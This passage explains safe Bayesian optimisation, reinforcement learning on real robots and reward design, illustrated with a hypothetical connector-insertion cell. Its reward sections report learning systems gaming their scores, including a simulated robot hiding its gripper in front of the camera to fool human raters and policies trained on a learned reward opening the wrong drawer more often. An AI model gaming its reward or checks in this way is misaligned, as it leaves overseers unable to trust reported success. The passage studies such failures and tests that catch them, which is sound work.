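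Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe's main criticism in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) is that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt-type methods lost the guarantee by replacing the proven multiplier with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2. In their numerical experiments, the true function fell significantly outside the supposed confidence range even in fairly benign cases.

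They then built a version of SafeOpt that uses a valid formula for the multiplier. It kept within the limit in simulation when given a correct B but committed significant violations when given a wrong one. An engineer has no reliable way to supply a correct B. The group's longer paper, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), explains that the available numerical methods generally estimate the norm from below, whereas safety requires an upper bound. The group knew of no practically relevant case in which anyone had derived such a bound from realistic engineering knowledge. For example, an engineer may know that peak force never exceeds 200 N, but curves with the same peak can have very different norms.

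The choice of kernel and length scale is a second assumption. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation usually estimates the length scale from the data as it runs. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed both beforehand, because estimates from data that the learner selects can make the confidence range too narrow. Many later studies of safe optimisation did the same, although Stenger and colleagues note that it is not always clear how to choose the values for an unknown machine. They cite a 2019 study of autonomous racing by Wischnewski and colleagues, which reported safety violations from badly chosen values.

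A simulation by Zagorowska and colleagues also shows how loosely a model can label settings "safe". They tuned the same simulated drive several times, changing only how the algorithm picked starting points for its internal search. By the end, the model classed between 0.3% and 76% of the possible settings as safe, depending on the run. The 76% came from the run that stopped earliest, after two iterations.

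Stenger and colleagues say that a constant multiplier may still produce usefully cautious behaviour, and the drone experiment fits that view. Menn and Trimpe belong to both this group and the critics', so the critics themselves concede the point. The critics demonstrated failures on synthetic functions, which proves that violations can happen but does not show how often they happen on real machines. An engineer can reasonably use SafeOpt with a multiplier of 2 or 3 as a careful search method, but its theorem is not evidence that the search will stay within a limit, because the theorem does not apply to that version.

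### Limiting the slope instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO). Its safety check uses two numbers that an engineer can interpret: the largest possible measurement error and the steepest possible slope of the constrained quantity (a Lipschitz bound). LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose promising trials, but not to decide which ones are safe. An engineer can therefore adjust the multiplier without weakening the check.

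Suppose the cell measures a peak force of 50 N at 1.00 m/s. The error is never more than 2 N, and the force never changes by more than 80 N for each metre per second of speed. The true force at 1.00 m/s is at most 52 N, so at a higher speed v it is at most

52 + 80(v − 1.00) N.

This stays within 60 N up to 1.10 m/s, and the learner may try any speed up to there.

The slope bound makes the learner cautious. Suppose the force really rises by only 20 N per m/s, so that it would reach 60 N at 1.50 m/s. Even if every measurement is exact, the first trials can go no further than 1.10, 1.175 and 1.23 m/s. The steps keep shrinking, and the learner never gets past 1.40 m/s. A lower slope bound would let it go faster, but a bound that is too low removes the protection. If a resonance made the force climb by 300 N per m/s above 1.05 m/s, the force at 1.10 m/s would be 66 N, and the learner would have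 classed that speed as safe.

Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving the slope bound from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Stenger and colleagues also mention sensitivity tests, but caution that finding a bound is not trivial. It is also hard to guarantee that errors will stay below the assumed maximum, since a single crooked connector can produce a reading unlike any earlier one. The advantage of LoSBO is that people who know the machine can debate whether a bound of 80 N per m/s is reasonable, while they have little basis for judging a value of B.

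LoSBO also evaluates a grid of settings. With 50 values for each of the connector cell's three settings, the grid has 125,000 points, and a fourth setting would raise that to 6.25 million. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB combines the same safety check with the upper confidence bound and searches from random starting points instead of a grid. Both methods performed well on synthetic test functions, and Menn and colleagues have since applied the Lipschitz approach to tuning a car's steering controller.

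### Drift and larger numbers of settings

The models so far assume that the machine stays the same. As the gripper wears, a force that the cell measured last month becomes a poor predictor of today's force. One remedy is to make the correlation between two trials decrease as the time between them grows. Suppose the initial standard deviation for peak force was 10 N and past trials reduced it to 3 N at 1.05 m/s. If the correlation with those trials falls to 0.9, the standard deviation rises to about 5.1 N. Even if the prediction stays at 52 N, the pessimistic value rises to 62 N, and SafeOpt stops allowing a setting that the cell has been using for weeks.

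Other methods keep the ordinary model and discard old results, either by using only the most recent ones (a sliding window) or by starting again when the model's predictions no longer match new results. Stenger and colleagues find that modelling the change works better when engineers know how the machine drifts, but they often don't. Only two of the 110 hardware studies in their review dealt with drift, one on a drone and the other on the semiconductor motion system. Both also used safe exploration.

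Drift is a particular problem for a safe method because the starting setting can also become unsafe, leaving the learner with no safe setting to return to. Berkenkamp and colleagues address the same problem for conditions such as battery level by adding them to the model as extra inputs. Their guarantee requires at least one known safe setting for every condition that occurs. If there is none, the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert. In the connector cell, this could happen when boards arrive from a new supplier.

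Adding settings slows the search, because each new one multiplies the number of combinations that the trials have to represent. The great majority of the hardware studies tuned fewer than ten settings, although researchers routinely tune more than a hundred in simulation. Researchers often deal with this by searching only near the current best combination and moving the search area gradually. This also tends to avoid unstable settings, but the learner may settle on a modest improvement when a much better combination lies further away. The ordinary method is adequate for the connector cell's three settings but would not be practical for the many parameters of a neural network.

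### What "safe" means here

In this literature, "safe" means that chosen measurements stayed within chosen limits. The first drone experiment set a minimum level of performance, while the positioning stage had limits on accuracy and vibration. A designer could choose a measurement more directly related to people's safety, such as the robot's smallest distance to an obstacle, an example given by Berkenkamp and colleagues. But the learner would still be predicting that distance from earlier trials, and a person may stand somewhere else in the next trial.

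The 60 N limit in the connector cell protects circuit boards. In every trial, the wrist sensor records how hard the connector meets the board. If the worker reaches across while the arm approaches at 1.05 m/s instead of 1.00 m/s, the arm may strike the worker's hand before it reaches the board. No trial has measured the force of that collision, so a predicted force of 52 N on the board, with a standard deviation of 3 N, contains no information about it.

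## Learning a task by trial on the real robot

Bayesian optimisation can tune the connector cell because an engineer has already written its program and left three numbers to be set. Other jobs are hard to program. If the connector hangs on the end of a flexible cable, the cable pulls it a different way on every board, and no engineer can list what the arm should do for each shape the cable might take. A policy can handle this variation because it chooses each movement from the current camera images and force readings, but its many weights need good values. Reinforcement learning finds these values by trial and error. The robot attempts the job, and the learner scores the attempt and adjusts the weights so that the robot repeats what scored well.

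### States, rewards and advantage

The state is everything about the cell that affects what happens next, such as the position of the arm, the bend in the cable and the friction between pins and holes. The robot never has all of this. It has an observation, which Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *RLinf-VLA*, describe as typically several camera views, an instruction in words and the robot's own joint readings. An action is a movement command. After each action the cell is in a new state and the learner receives a reward, which is a number. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and the learner tries to maximise the expected total

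r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward after the first action, r₁ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The simplest reward is 1 for a finished job and 0 for everything else. Although this reward specifies only success, discounting also favors faster motions. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per action and ten actions a second, seating the connector after 3 seconds is worth 0.99³⁰ = 0.74, while seating it after 6 seconds is worth 0.55.

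A reward at the end does not show which of the 30 actions helped. The learner therefore estimates a value function V, the total reward it can expect from a given state if the robot carries on with its present policy. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no discount, V is simply the chance of success. Suppose the pins are resting on the board 1 mm from their holes, and from there the arm seats 60% of connectors, so V = 0.6. If the arm slides the connector to the left and reaches a position from which 80% succeed, that action did better than expected by 0.2. If it presses down and bends a pin, the chance may drop to 0.1, and the action did worse than expected by 0.5. This difference is the advantage:

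A = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. Strictly, the advantage is the average of this quantity over everything that might follow the action. The learner makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

V is usually a neural network too, and the learner trains it on the same recorded episodes. Its estimates are poor early in training, so the learner may make actions more likely even when they didn't help.

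### Why people come first

A policy with random weights moves the arm aimlessly. If it seated one connector in 10,000 attempts, and each attempt took 10 seconds plus 10 seconds to reset, the first reward would arrive after about 56 hours on average. Until then, every attempt would score 0, so the learning algorithm would have no basis for favoring one action over another. Most of those attempts would also push a connector into the wrong place on a board.

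Failures in simulation don't damage equipment, and Zang and colleagues report 98% success across 130 simulated tasks in one benchmark after training in simulation. But *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews evidence that some policies with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. A simulator also has to reproduce how cables bend and how pins catch on the edge of a hole, whereas practice on the real robot includes those effects automatically.

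Engineers begin with demonstrations to avoid the random phase. A person steers the arm through the job with a hand controller (teleoperation), and the network learns to output the same actions for the same observations. This is imitation learning, and training an existing network this way is supervised fine-tuning. Imitation learning is weak at correcting errors because a skilled person's demonstrations contain few mistakes. When the arm drifts 2 mm off, it reaches a position the person never visited, where the network outputs a bad action and the arm drifts further.

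Corrections fill that gap by recording recoveries from states that the policy actually reaches. The robot runs its own policy while a person watches, takes over when the robot goes wrong and steers it back. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by a team from Tsinghua University, Infinigence AI and the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, reports results on five tabletop tasks. Fine-tuning on demonstrations gave an average success rate of 36.3%, and adding corrections that several people made on several robots raised it to 81.0%. Corrections from only one robot sometimes worsened performance on the harder tasks, possibly because the network had adapted to one machine and one person's habits.

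Copying people also limits how well a robot can perform. Six teleoperators performed the same five tasks in that study and succeeded about 81% of the time, almost exactly the rate the policy reached by copying corrections. Teleoperation is clumsy because the person works through cameras and a controller and can't feel the plug meet the socket. To do better, the robot needs to learn from its own attempts, with some way of telling which of them went well.

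### HIL-SERL: one task, with a person at the controls

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a method that trains a policy for a single precise task using human demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts.

A person first records some successful demonstrations. An image classifier then learns to distinguish finished from unfinished work, and its output becomes the reward, though such classifiers can be fooled. The robot starts attempting the task with a person ready to take over. At every time step, the system stores the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation, whether the robot or the person was in control.

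From these records the learner trains a critic, a network Q(s, a) that estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For each record it computes a target,

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the current policy would choose next. Suppose the critic rates "slide left" at 0.5, and the record shows that the slide led to a position where the policy's next action rates 0.8. With no reward yet and γ = 0.99, the target is 0.79, so the learner moves its estimate up from 0.5 towards 0.79. It then adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly.

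The target doesn't depend on who chose the recorded action, so demonstrations, corrections and failed attempts from an hour ago are all valid training data. Engineers call such a method off-policy. It learns far more from each minute on the robot than a method that must discard its data after every update. The critic rates human actions too. If a person's correction took a slow detour and the robot has since found a shorter way, the critic rates the shorter way higher and the policy learns to take it, whereas an imitation learner would have copied the detour.

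The training set-up can be small. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which compares a related method with HIL-SERL, uses one UR5e arm with a two-finger gripper and 20 successful demonstrations for each of five tasks. A person makes corrections with a SpaceMouse, a knob pushed and twisted to steer the arm. In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate that methods that update the policy on the robot need tens of minutes to hours of data collection, with substantial human effort. At ten actions a second, two hours of practice produces 72,000 actions, a small fraction of the millions of interactions that deep reinforcement learning typically needs when it starts from scratch.

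For the connector cell, somebody would need to sit beside the arm for perhaps an afternoon to produce a policy for this connector on this board. A different connector would probably need another afternoon.

### Vision-language-action models and RECAP

Developers build a vision-language-action model by taking a network already trained on images and text from the internet and training it further on robot data until it outputs movements. Kadam and Parsa trace the term to RT-2, the first such model, and find that most recent ones have 3 to 7 billion parameters. A user can instruct the model in words, such as "put the charger in the box", and it may recognise a charger that appeared in no robot demonstration. Because a network this large may run only a few times a second, it usually outputs a chunk of future actions at once, and the robot carries out part of that chunk while the network computes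 the next one.

Reinforcement learning is harder with a network this size. Zang and colleagues call off-policy training of these models an open problem, mainly because it's hard to keep stable. The American company Physical Intelligence avoids part of the difficulty with a method called RECAP, which gives the model the advantage as an extra input and otherwise trains it much as in ordinary imitation learning.

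Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) compares the procedure to how a person learns to assemble boxes, through instruction, then coaching, then practice. The robot's equivalents are demonstrations, live corrections and its own attempts. The company's technical paper, by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), describes training a value function alongside the model. The system uses this function to estimate the advantage of each recorded action, and labels the action "yes" if the advantage exceeds a threshold and "no" otherwise. The model then learns to reproduce the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an additional input. At work, the robot runs with the label set to "yes".

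Suppose that, with the pins resting off their holes, 70% of the recorded actions press straight down and 30% slide first. The label is "yes" for 20% of the presses and 80% of the slides. Among all actions labelled "yes", the share of slides is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%.

A model that copied every attempt would slide 30% of the time. With the label set to "yes", the same model slides 63% of the time. If the robot then collects new attempts this way, and the same share of each kind of attempt is labelled "yes" as before, a second round of training raises the figure to 87%. Neither round requires the unstable kind of update, and bad attempts are useful because the model learns to associate them with "no".

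An engineer can also exaggerate the difference between labelled and ordinary behaviour when the robot runs. Amin and colleagues caution that strong exaggeration can push actions to the extremes of the model's range and make the robot behave aggressively. If a person is beside the cell, this is a reason to fix the strength of the exaggeration before release.

Physical Intelligence applied RECAP to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. By the company's measurements, RECAP more than doubled throughput (successful jobs per hour) on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The trained robots probably also worked faster, because fewer failures could explain the whole gain only if most attempts had failed at the start. For example, if failures fell from 50% to 25%, successes per attempt would rise by half, and the robot would still need to make a third more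 attempts per hour to double its throughput.

RECAP has done less well when used outside Physical Intelligence. The fleet study compared its own method with a version of RECAP trained from the same starting policies. That version's success rate averaged about 86% over the five tasks, and on phone packaging it fell from 79.2% to 75.0%. It had only one round of training, and the people running it were testing a competing method, so the comparison is weak evidence of what Physical Intelligence's engineers would have achieved.

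### Ninety-six robots sharing one policy

Corrections require a skilled person who watches closely, and a factory with 100 robots would need many such people. AgiBot's *Learning While Deploying* (2026) pooled attempts and human corrections from 16 two-armed robots to train one policy for eight tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs lasting 3 to 5 minutes. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%, but people still stepped in during training.

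*Learning from Fleet Experience* dropped the corrections after the initial training. Its method, Collective Experience Learning, runs as a loop:

1. Each robot attempts the task with the shared policy. An operator marks the result as success or failure and resets the scene.
2. Successful episodes go into a common store.
3. For each failure, the learner takes up to three seconds of recording that end about a third of a second before the episode did. The trouble usually began somewhere in there.
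4. It searches the successful episodes for stretches in which the camera views and joint positions looked most alike, and keeps the ten closest.
5. The network trains on the actions in the successful episodes, with those stretches (plus a second on either side) appearing more often. The updated policy goes back to the robots.

The search compares the failed clip frame by frame with each successful episode. It allows for the successful robot taking up to twice as long over the same stretch, and ranks the matches by the average distance between paired frames. Failures only direct practice towards the situations in which robots fail, and the network never copies a failed action. The corrective example may come from a different robot that handled the same situation well.

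The researchers tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had taken no part in the training.

| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Clothes folding | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The flower result is a difference of one trial in 120 and could easily be chance. The other differences are much too large to be likely chance. Phone packaging is the closest to factory work. The robot places a manual, cable, charger, case and phone in a box and closes the lid, which takes two to three minutes. It succeeded in 118 of 120 trials (98.3%), which is compatible with a true failure rate between about 0.5% and 6%. At the connector cell's rate of 360 boards an hour, that range would mean between 2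 and 21 failed boards an hour.

With 16 robots, the phone packaging policy reached a success rate of only 86.7%. Every robot practised for the same length of time, so the larger fleet also collected more data, and the results don't separate the benefit of more practice from that of more varied robots. With eight robots, training lowered the success rate on both phone packaging and stool assembly, so a small plant that copied the method might end up with a worse policy than the one it bought.

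The choice of what to practise matters just as much. When the researchers switched off the search and let 16 robots train on all successful episodes equally, the success rate for phone packaging fell to 64.2%, about 15 points below the starting policy. It was 57.5% when they removed the extra second on either side of each matched stretch, and 75.0% when they sent the robots a new policy every 100 training steps instead of every 500. Success labels were available in all of these runs, so training only on successful episodes can still make a policy worse.

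The 96-robot run took less than seven working hours and produced 9,834 episodes, or about 24 a minute. A person had to label each episode and reset the scene. If that took one minute, about 24 people would have been busy at any moment. The operators needed less skill than teleoperators, but the robots still depended on them for labels, resets and constant safety monitoring.

Hardware and network faults were routine. The team logged 30 faults on 22 of the robots. If faults that began within two minutes of each other count as one event, the fleet had a new event every 22 minutes on average. Software restarted each robot's control process separately while the others carried on, so faults took up 1.3% of the fleet's time. Remote servers computed the robots' actions, so an action based on a crashed process's camera image could arrive after the replacement process had started. The software had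 to discard such actions, because the robot would otherwise have moved according to a scene that no longer existed.

### Finding out what to practise

Resets are the other large demand on people's time. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of them by letting the robot begin each task from wherever the last one ended. If a cube is in a bowl, for example, the robot can practise taking it out. The system, FIND, uses a general-purpose vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to identify which of eight listed tasks are possible with the objects as they are on the table. After each attempt, the model compares pictures from before and after to judge whether the attempt succeeded.

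FIND is more likely to choose the possible tasks at which the robot has recently done badly. Each task gets a weight of 1 minus its success rate over the last 20 attempts, with a small minimum so that the robot keeps practising every task. If three tasks are possible and their recent success rates are 90%, 60% and 30%, their weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the chances of choosing them are 8%, 33% and 58%.

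The large model that drives the arm stays frozen. A small second network learns a correction, and the robot executes

base action + α × correction,

where α limits how far the result can depart from what the frozen model proposed. A critic compares the corrected action with the original one, and the robot uses the correction only if the critic predicts a clear enough gain. This is a useful arrangement for anyone who has to approve a cell, because an engineer can state the largest possible departure as a number. It limits the departure at each step only, though, and small departures in the same direction add up over an episode.

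Over five separate training runs, the average success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. One six-hour run contained 456 episodes. People had to rearrange the table 30 times, or about once every 12 minutes, mostly because the robot had dropped something in an awkward pose. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. The vision-language model's verdicts matched those of human annotators on all 100 test pairs of pictures, though with a sample that small the true error rate could still be up to about 3%.

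FIND suits laboratories better than factories. Fang and colleagues chose four pairs of tasks that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer, and acknowledge that the approach may not extend to jobs that leave the robot with nothing further to practise once they are done. Pressing a connector into a board is such a job, because pulling it out again may damage the pins. A plant could set aside a practice cell with sockets made for repeated use, but the robot would then train on a different part from the one the plant sells. A success rate of 72% after six hours of practice is also far too low for a production line.

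### Adapting with fixed weights

All of the methods so far change the weights of a network. Shi and colleagues instead give the model a memory, without changing its weights. The memory holds a compressed record of earlier episodes, including what the robot observed, what it did, and whether that earned a reward. The model uses this record when choosing its next action.

A model has to learn to use such a record. Shi and colleagues train theirs on histories in which performance improves, so that it learns to continue the improvement. They make some of these histories by recording the robot working alone, then with a person steering the first third of each episode, then the first two thirds, and finally the whole episode. During use, the model treats its own recent episodes as the start of such a history.

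In a small experiment, the robot had a power adapter, a green plate and a yellow plate, and was instructed to put the adapter "into the plate". Only one colour earned the reward, and the robot had no information about which. Over 44 runs, its success rate rose after the first episode, once the memory contained a result.

The evidence for better handling of objects is weaker. In 45 runs of a fruit-placing task, the original model succeeded 21 times. The model with memory did slightly worse in its first episode, when the memory was empty, and succeeded 28 times in its fourth. The gain of 7 successes over the original model is about one and a half standard errors, so chance could explain it. In simulation, with far more trials, the average success rate over 12 tasks rose from 50.9% to 63.4%.

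VLRLA's weights stay fixed during a shift, but the robot's behavior changes as its memory fills. Comparing the weight files from before and after the shift would not reveal this change. An acceptance test would therefore have to specify what the memory contains when the test begins. Shi and colleagues found that a memory recorded in one run could give another run of the same task a better start, so a plant could copy memories from robot to robot. A plant can also undo everything the robot has learned by clearing its memory, which is much simpler than retraining a network.

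### What has happened in factories

Fang and colleagues note that vision-language-action models are typically deployed as frozen policies. A report that a robot running one works on a production line therefore doesn't usually show that the robot learns there. To judge such a report, readers need to know who counted the failures, over what period, how often people helped, and whether the network was changing at the time.

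Company announcements are a poor source of these facts. AgiBot announced a pilot line using reinforcement learning with Longcheer, a Chinese electronics manufacturer, in November 2025, and a shift by its Genie G2 robots on a tablet line in April 2026, but both are company claims. The 98.3% for phone packaging, on robots of the same G2 model, comes from a staged test and is not a production record. Physical Intelligence's box assembly took place in a factory, but the company measured the results itself. RECAP also improves a policy in rounds of training between periods of use, so the gain the company reports is the difference between successive versions of the policy, not an improvement the robot made during a shift.

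The most detailed factory account comes from Siemens and reports disappointing results. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes about two weeks of work in a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. The team wanted two robot arms to pick a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable out of a pile and tuck it into a box beside the product so that the lid would close flat. They used only imitation learning, so the robot did not learn from its own attempts, and they froze the policy whenever they tested it.

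The team had already collected around 900 demonstrations in a laboratory copy of the cell. There they found that they could not teach the robot some of the things a human packer does. A person shakes the bag to settle its contents, but the model has no memory of its previous movements, so it could not learn to repeat one a few times and stop. A person also curls the bag to fit the gap, which was too hard to demonstrate reliably by remote control. The team replaced both with simpler steps, in which one arm lifts the bag so that gravity settles the parts and the other pushes the contents down.

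In the factory they collected another 2,535 episodes, about ten hours of recordings. They started with easy arrangements of a few neatly settled bags and removed one simplification at a time, moving on only when the policy succeeded in at least 70% of tests. Between rounds they recorded recoveries from the mistakes they had observed.

For the final test, the robots had to empty a bin of 30 bags, with one minute for each attempt. Each bag was removed after the attempt, whether or not the robot had packed it, so a failure never disturbed the next attempt as it would on a real line. In the two trials with fully scrambled bags, the most common fault was leaving some of the contents on top of the product, in 65% of failed attempts. The robot picked up more than one bag in 23%, did not push the bag fully into the box in 15%, and had a poor or failed grasp in another 15%.

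Zhu and colleagues write that the success rate did not meet expectations. Their percentages allow a rough estimate of it. One fault occurred in 23% of the failures in one trial and 7.7% in the other, which fits 3 and 1 out of 13 failures, or 6 and 2 out of 26. Each trial had 30 attempts, so the robots would have packed either 57% or 13% of the bags. The higher figure is more plausible because the policy had passed the 70% mark on easier arrangements. Even at that rate, a person would have to repack more than 150 boxes in a shift of 360.

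More practice might not have fixed the most common failures. Zhu and colleagues trace a large share of the failures to cameras that had a poor view of the bag, and a robot can't learn to correct for something its cameras don't show. They propose adding a view from the second arm's wrist camera. They also found a flaw in how they had recorded recoveries. A person had steered the robot into each mistake before demonstrating the way out, and these staged mistakes may have differed from the ones the policy made by itself. For future projects, they recommend letting the policy run until it fails and then having a person take over, which is how HIL-SERL collects its corrections.

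## The score the system is told to improve

Iterative learning control, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning all improve whatever score an engineer gives them. For a motion controller, that score can be the tracking error, which is close to what the engineer wants. For a whole production cell, the score is further from the factory's goal. That goal is to make a profit on boards that work for years, but the learning algorithm needs a result within seconds or minutes.

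### Building a score from measurements

A designer usually has to combine several measurements. For the connector cell, an hourly score could be

score = aG − bS − cE − dW,

where G is the number of good boards, S the number of scrapped boards, E the energy used and W an estimate of wear. The letters a to d are weights, ideally in dollars. Cycle time affects the score through G, and so does yield, the share of boards that pass inspection.

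All of these quantities only approximate what the manufacturer wants. A shorter cycle adds to sales only if the next station can take the extra boards. Yield counts boards that pass a test, including any with a crack too fine for the test to detect. Scrap counts boards thrown away, so it also falls when inspectors let doubtful boards through. An energy meter on the arm doesn't measure the compressed air that a gripper may use. Wear is the hardest to measure, and a designer may have to estimate it from motor currents. The learning system can then lower the estimate while overloading a bearing that the formula leaves out.

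How the designer combines the measurements also matters. A common factory measure, overall equipment effectiveness, multiplies the share of planned time that a machine runs by its speed relative to an ideal speed and by the share of parts that are good. If a cell with no rejects starts running 25% faster but spoils one part in five, the measure stays the same, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The plant gets the same number of good parts but uses 25% more material.

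### A faster cycle that loses money

Suppose the connector cell is scored only on boards per hour, and the learner cuts the cycle from 10 seconds to 8. Each board earns $1, but each one that fails after reaching a customer costs $50. The faster insertion raises the share of boards that fail this way from 0.1% to 0.6%.

| | 10-second cycle | 8-second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Boards per hour | 360 | 450 |
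| Later field failures per hour of production | 0.36 | 2.7 |
| Earnings per hour | $360 | $450 |
| Cost of field failures | $18 | $135 |
| Value per hour | $342 | $315 |

The visible score rises by 25% while the real value falls by 8%. The faster cycle would have increased the real value if the failure rate had stayed below 0.48%, so the right decision depends on about one board in 800. All of these boards passed the end-of-line test, so counting only good boards would not have helped.

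Subtracting $50 from the score for every field failure would include the missing cost, but only once the failed board comes back. If that takes three months, the cell loses $27 an hour in the meantime, or about $58,000 if it runs around the clock. A learner that makes more than 30 decisions a day will have made about 3,000 by then. The plant can connect a failed board to the settings that produced it only if it stored those settings with the board's serial number. Some failed boards never come back because the customer throws them away.

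### Sensors and classifiers that accept unfinished work

A score can also rise because the measurement is wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task. In the connector cell, a switch that closes when the connector sits low enough might also close when the arm crushes a bent pin under the connector.

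OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about joint work with DeepMind, describes a well-known early case. People compared pairs of short video clips and chose the better one, and the learner built its reward from their choices. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The post does not explain how the team discovered this, but they then added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The accompanying paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), reports that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the robot's interactions, so a single misjudged clip could influence a large amount of training.

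*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, NVIDIA, 2026) took the reward from an image classifier, as HIL-SERL does, in laboratory tests similar to the connector job, including pressing memory modules into their sockets. The robot received a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's output exceeded 0.85. The classifier used two wrist-camera images and the arm's position and velocity, but no force reading.

Cameras are a poor way to judge this kind of work. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, comparing each verdict with the source's label. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures identified correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model scored 0.77, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on contact between parts. When the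 evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to output "success", and longer reasoning did not correct this.

In the connector cell, 0.60 could mean that a classifier recognises 80% of good boards and 40% of bad ones. If 2% of the cell's 360 boards an hour are bad, the classifier would pass four of the seven bad boards each hour and reject about 71 good ones. The classifier in *PAKT* was trained for its own tasks and may well do better, but a general model is not a safe substitute for an electrical test.

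A stricter threshold for success helps somewhat. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model asked for a plain yes or no passed too many failed attempts. Counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 cut these errors substantially. However, a stricter threshold may also reject more real successes, and it does not help when the model is confidently wrong.

Classifiers may also overlook damage done during a task. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with the judgements of people who had watched the same real robots. The models ranked pairs of attempts as people did in 72–77% of cases for picking and placing, but in only 52–62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot that was supposed to lift a lid without hitting a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl, yet all three models kept raising its reward.

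Some of these models may partly be measuring elapsed time. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. One common measure of quality checks whether later frames score higher, and a dummy evaluator that used only elapsed time got a perfect result on it. When a robot that was putting books back knocked over the shelf, only five of the nine evaluators whose results are shown for that video lowered their scores. None of the 27 could indicate that the camera had missed the decisive moment.

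### How a rising success rate can hide a new failure

An engineer might accept an imperfect reward if the robot clearly gets better at the job. In *RoboReward* (2026), training a real arm with a learned reward raised success from 5% to 50% on one task and from 10% to 80% on another, over 20 trials each, although rewards from a person worked better.

But success can rise along with a harmful kind of failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to open the middle of several drawers, using rewards from the reward model *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). Success rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer also rose, from 14% to 25%. The team then ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table.

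| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own record of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, after the repair described below | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Luo and colleagues noticed the problem because they labelled outcomes in the simulator from the drawers' actual positions, which Robometer does not receive. Two checks that are more commonly used would not have revealed it. The success rate had gone up, and Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. That figure was only 54% when the comparison included only wrong-drawer failures.

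The explanation is simple arithmetic. In an idealised form of this training, each attempt becomes more or less common in proportion to

e^(r/β),

where r is its reward and β sets how closely the policy must stay to its original behaviour. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If 1/β is 2 and every attempt scores its group's average, training multiplies the three groups by 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4. After rescaling to 100%, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Opening the wrong drawer does not have to score higher than opening the right one. It only has to score higher than the average attempt, and most attempts achieved very little.

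The connector cell could have the same problem. A half-seated connector looks much like a fully seated one. If most early attempts miss the holes completely, training could make both half-seated and fully seated connectors more common.

This explanation also gives engineers a test to run before training. They let the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, label each outcome and score it with the proposed reward. If a harmful failure scores above the average of the attempts it could replace, training will probably make it more common. The test was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. The test works only for failures that someone has thought to label.

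To fix this, they took the final scene of each simulated attempt, returned every object the instruction did not name to its original place, and scored new images of that scene. This removed the credit for moving the wrong drawer. A factory can use this method only if it trains in simulation, because nobody can put a real drawer back before the camera records it.

The accuracy a reward needs depends on its use. Liang, Lin and colleagues found the best evaluators good enough to select recordings of whole attempts, but none good enough to serve as a reward throughout training, when optimisation pushes the learner towards behaviour that scores well.

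### When learning changes the data

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that a policy can reach situations missing from the training data of the classifier that judges success. The classifier may wrongly label these situations as successes, and the policy then returns to them because they are rewarded. Similarly, a classifier trained on boards pressed at 40 N may misclassify boards that bend under 55 N.

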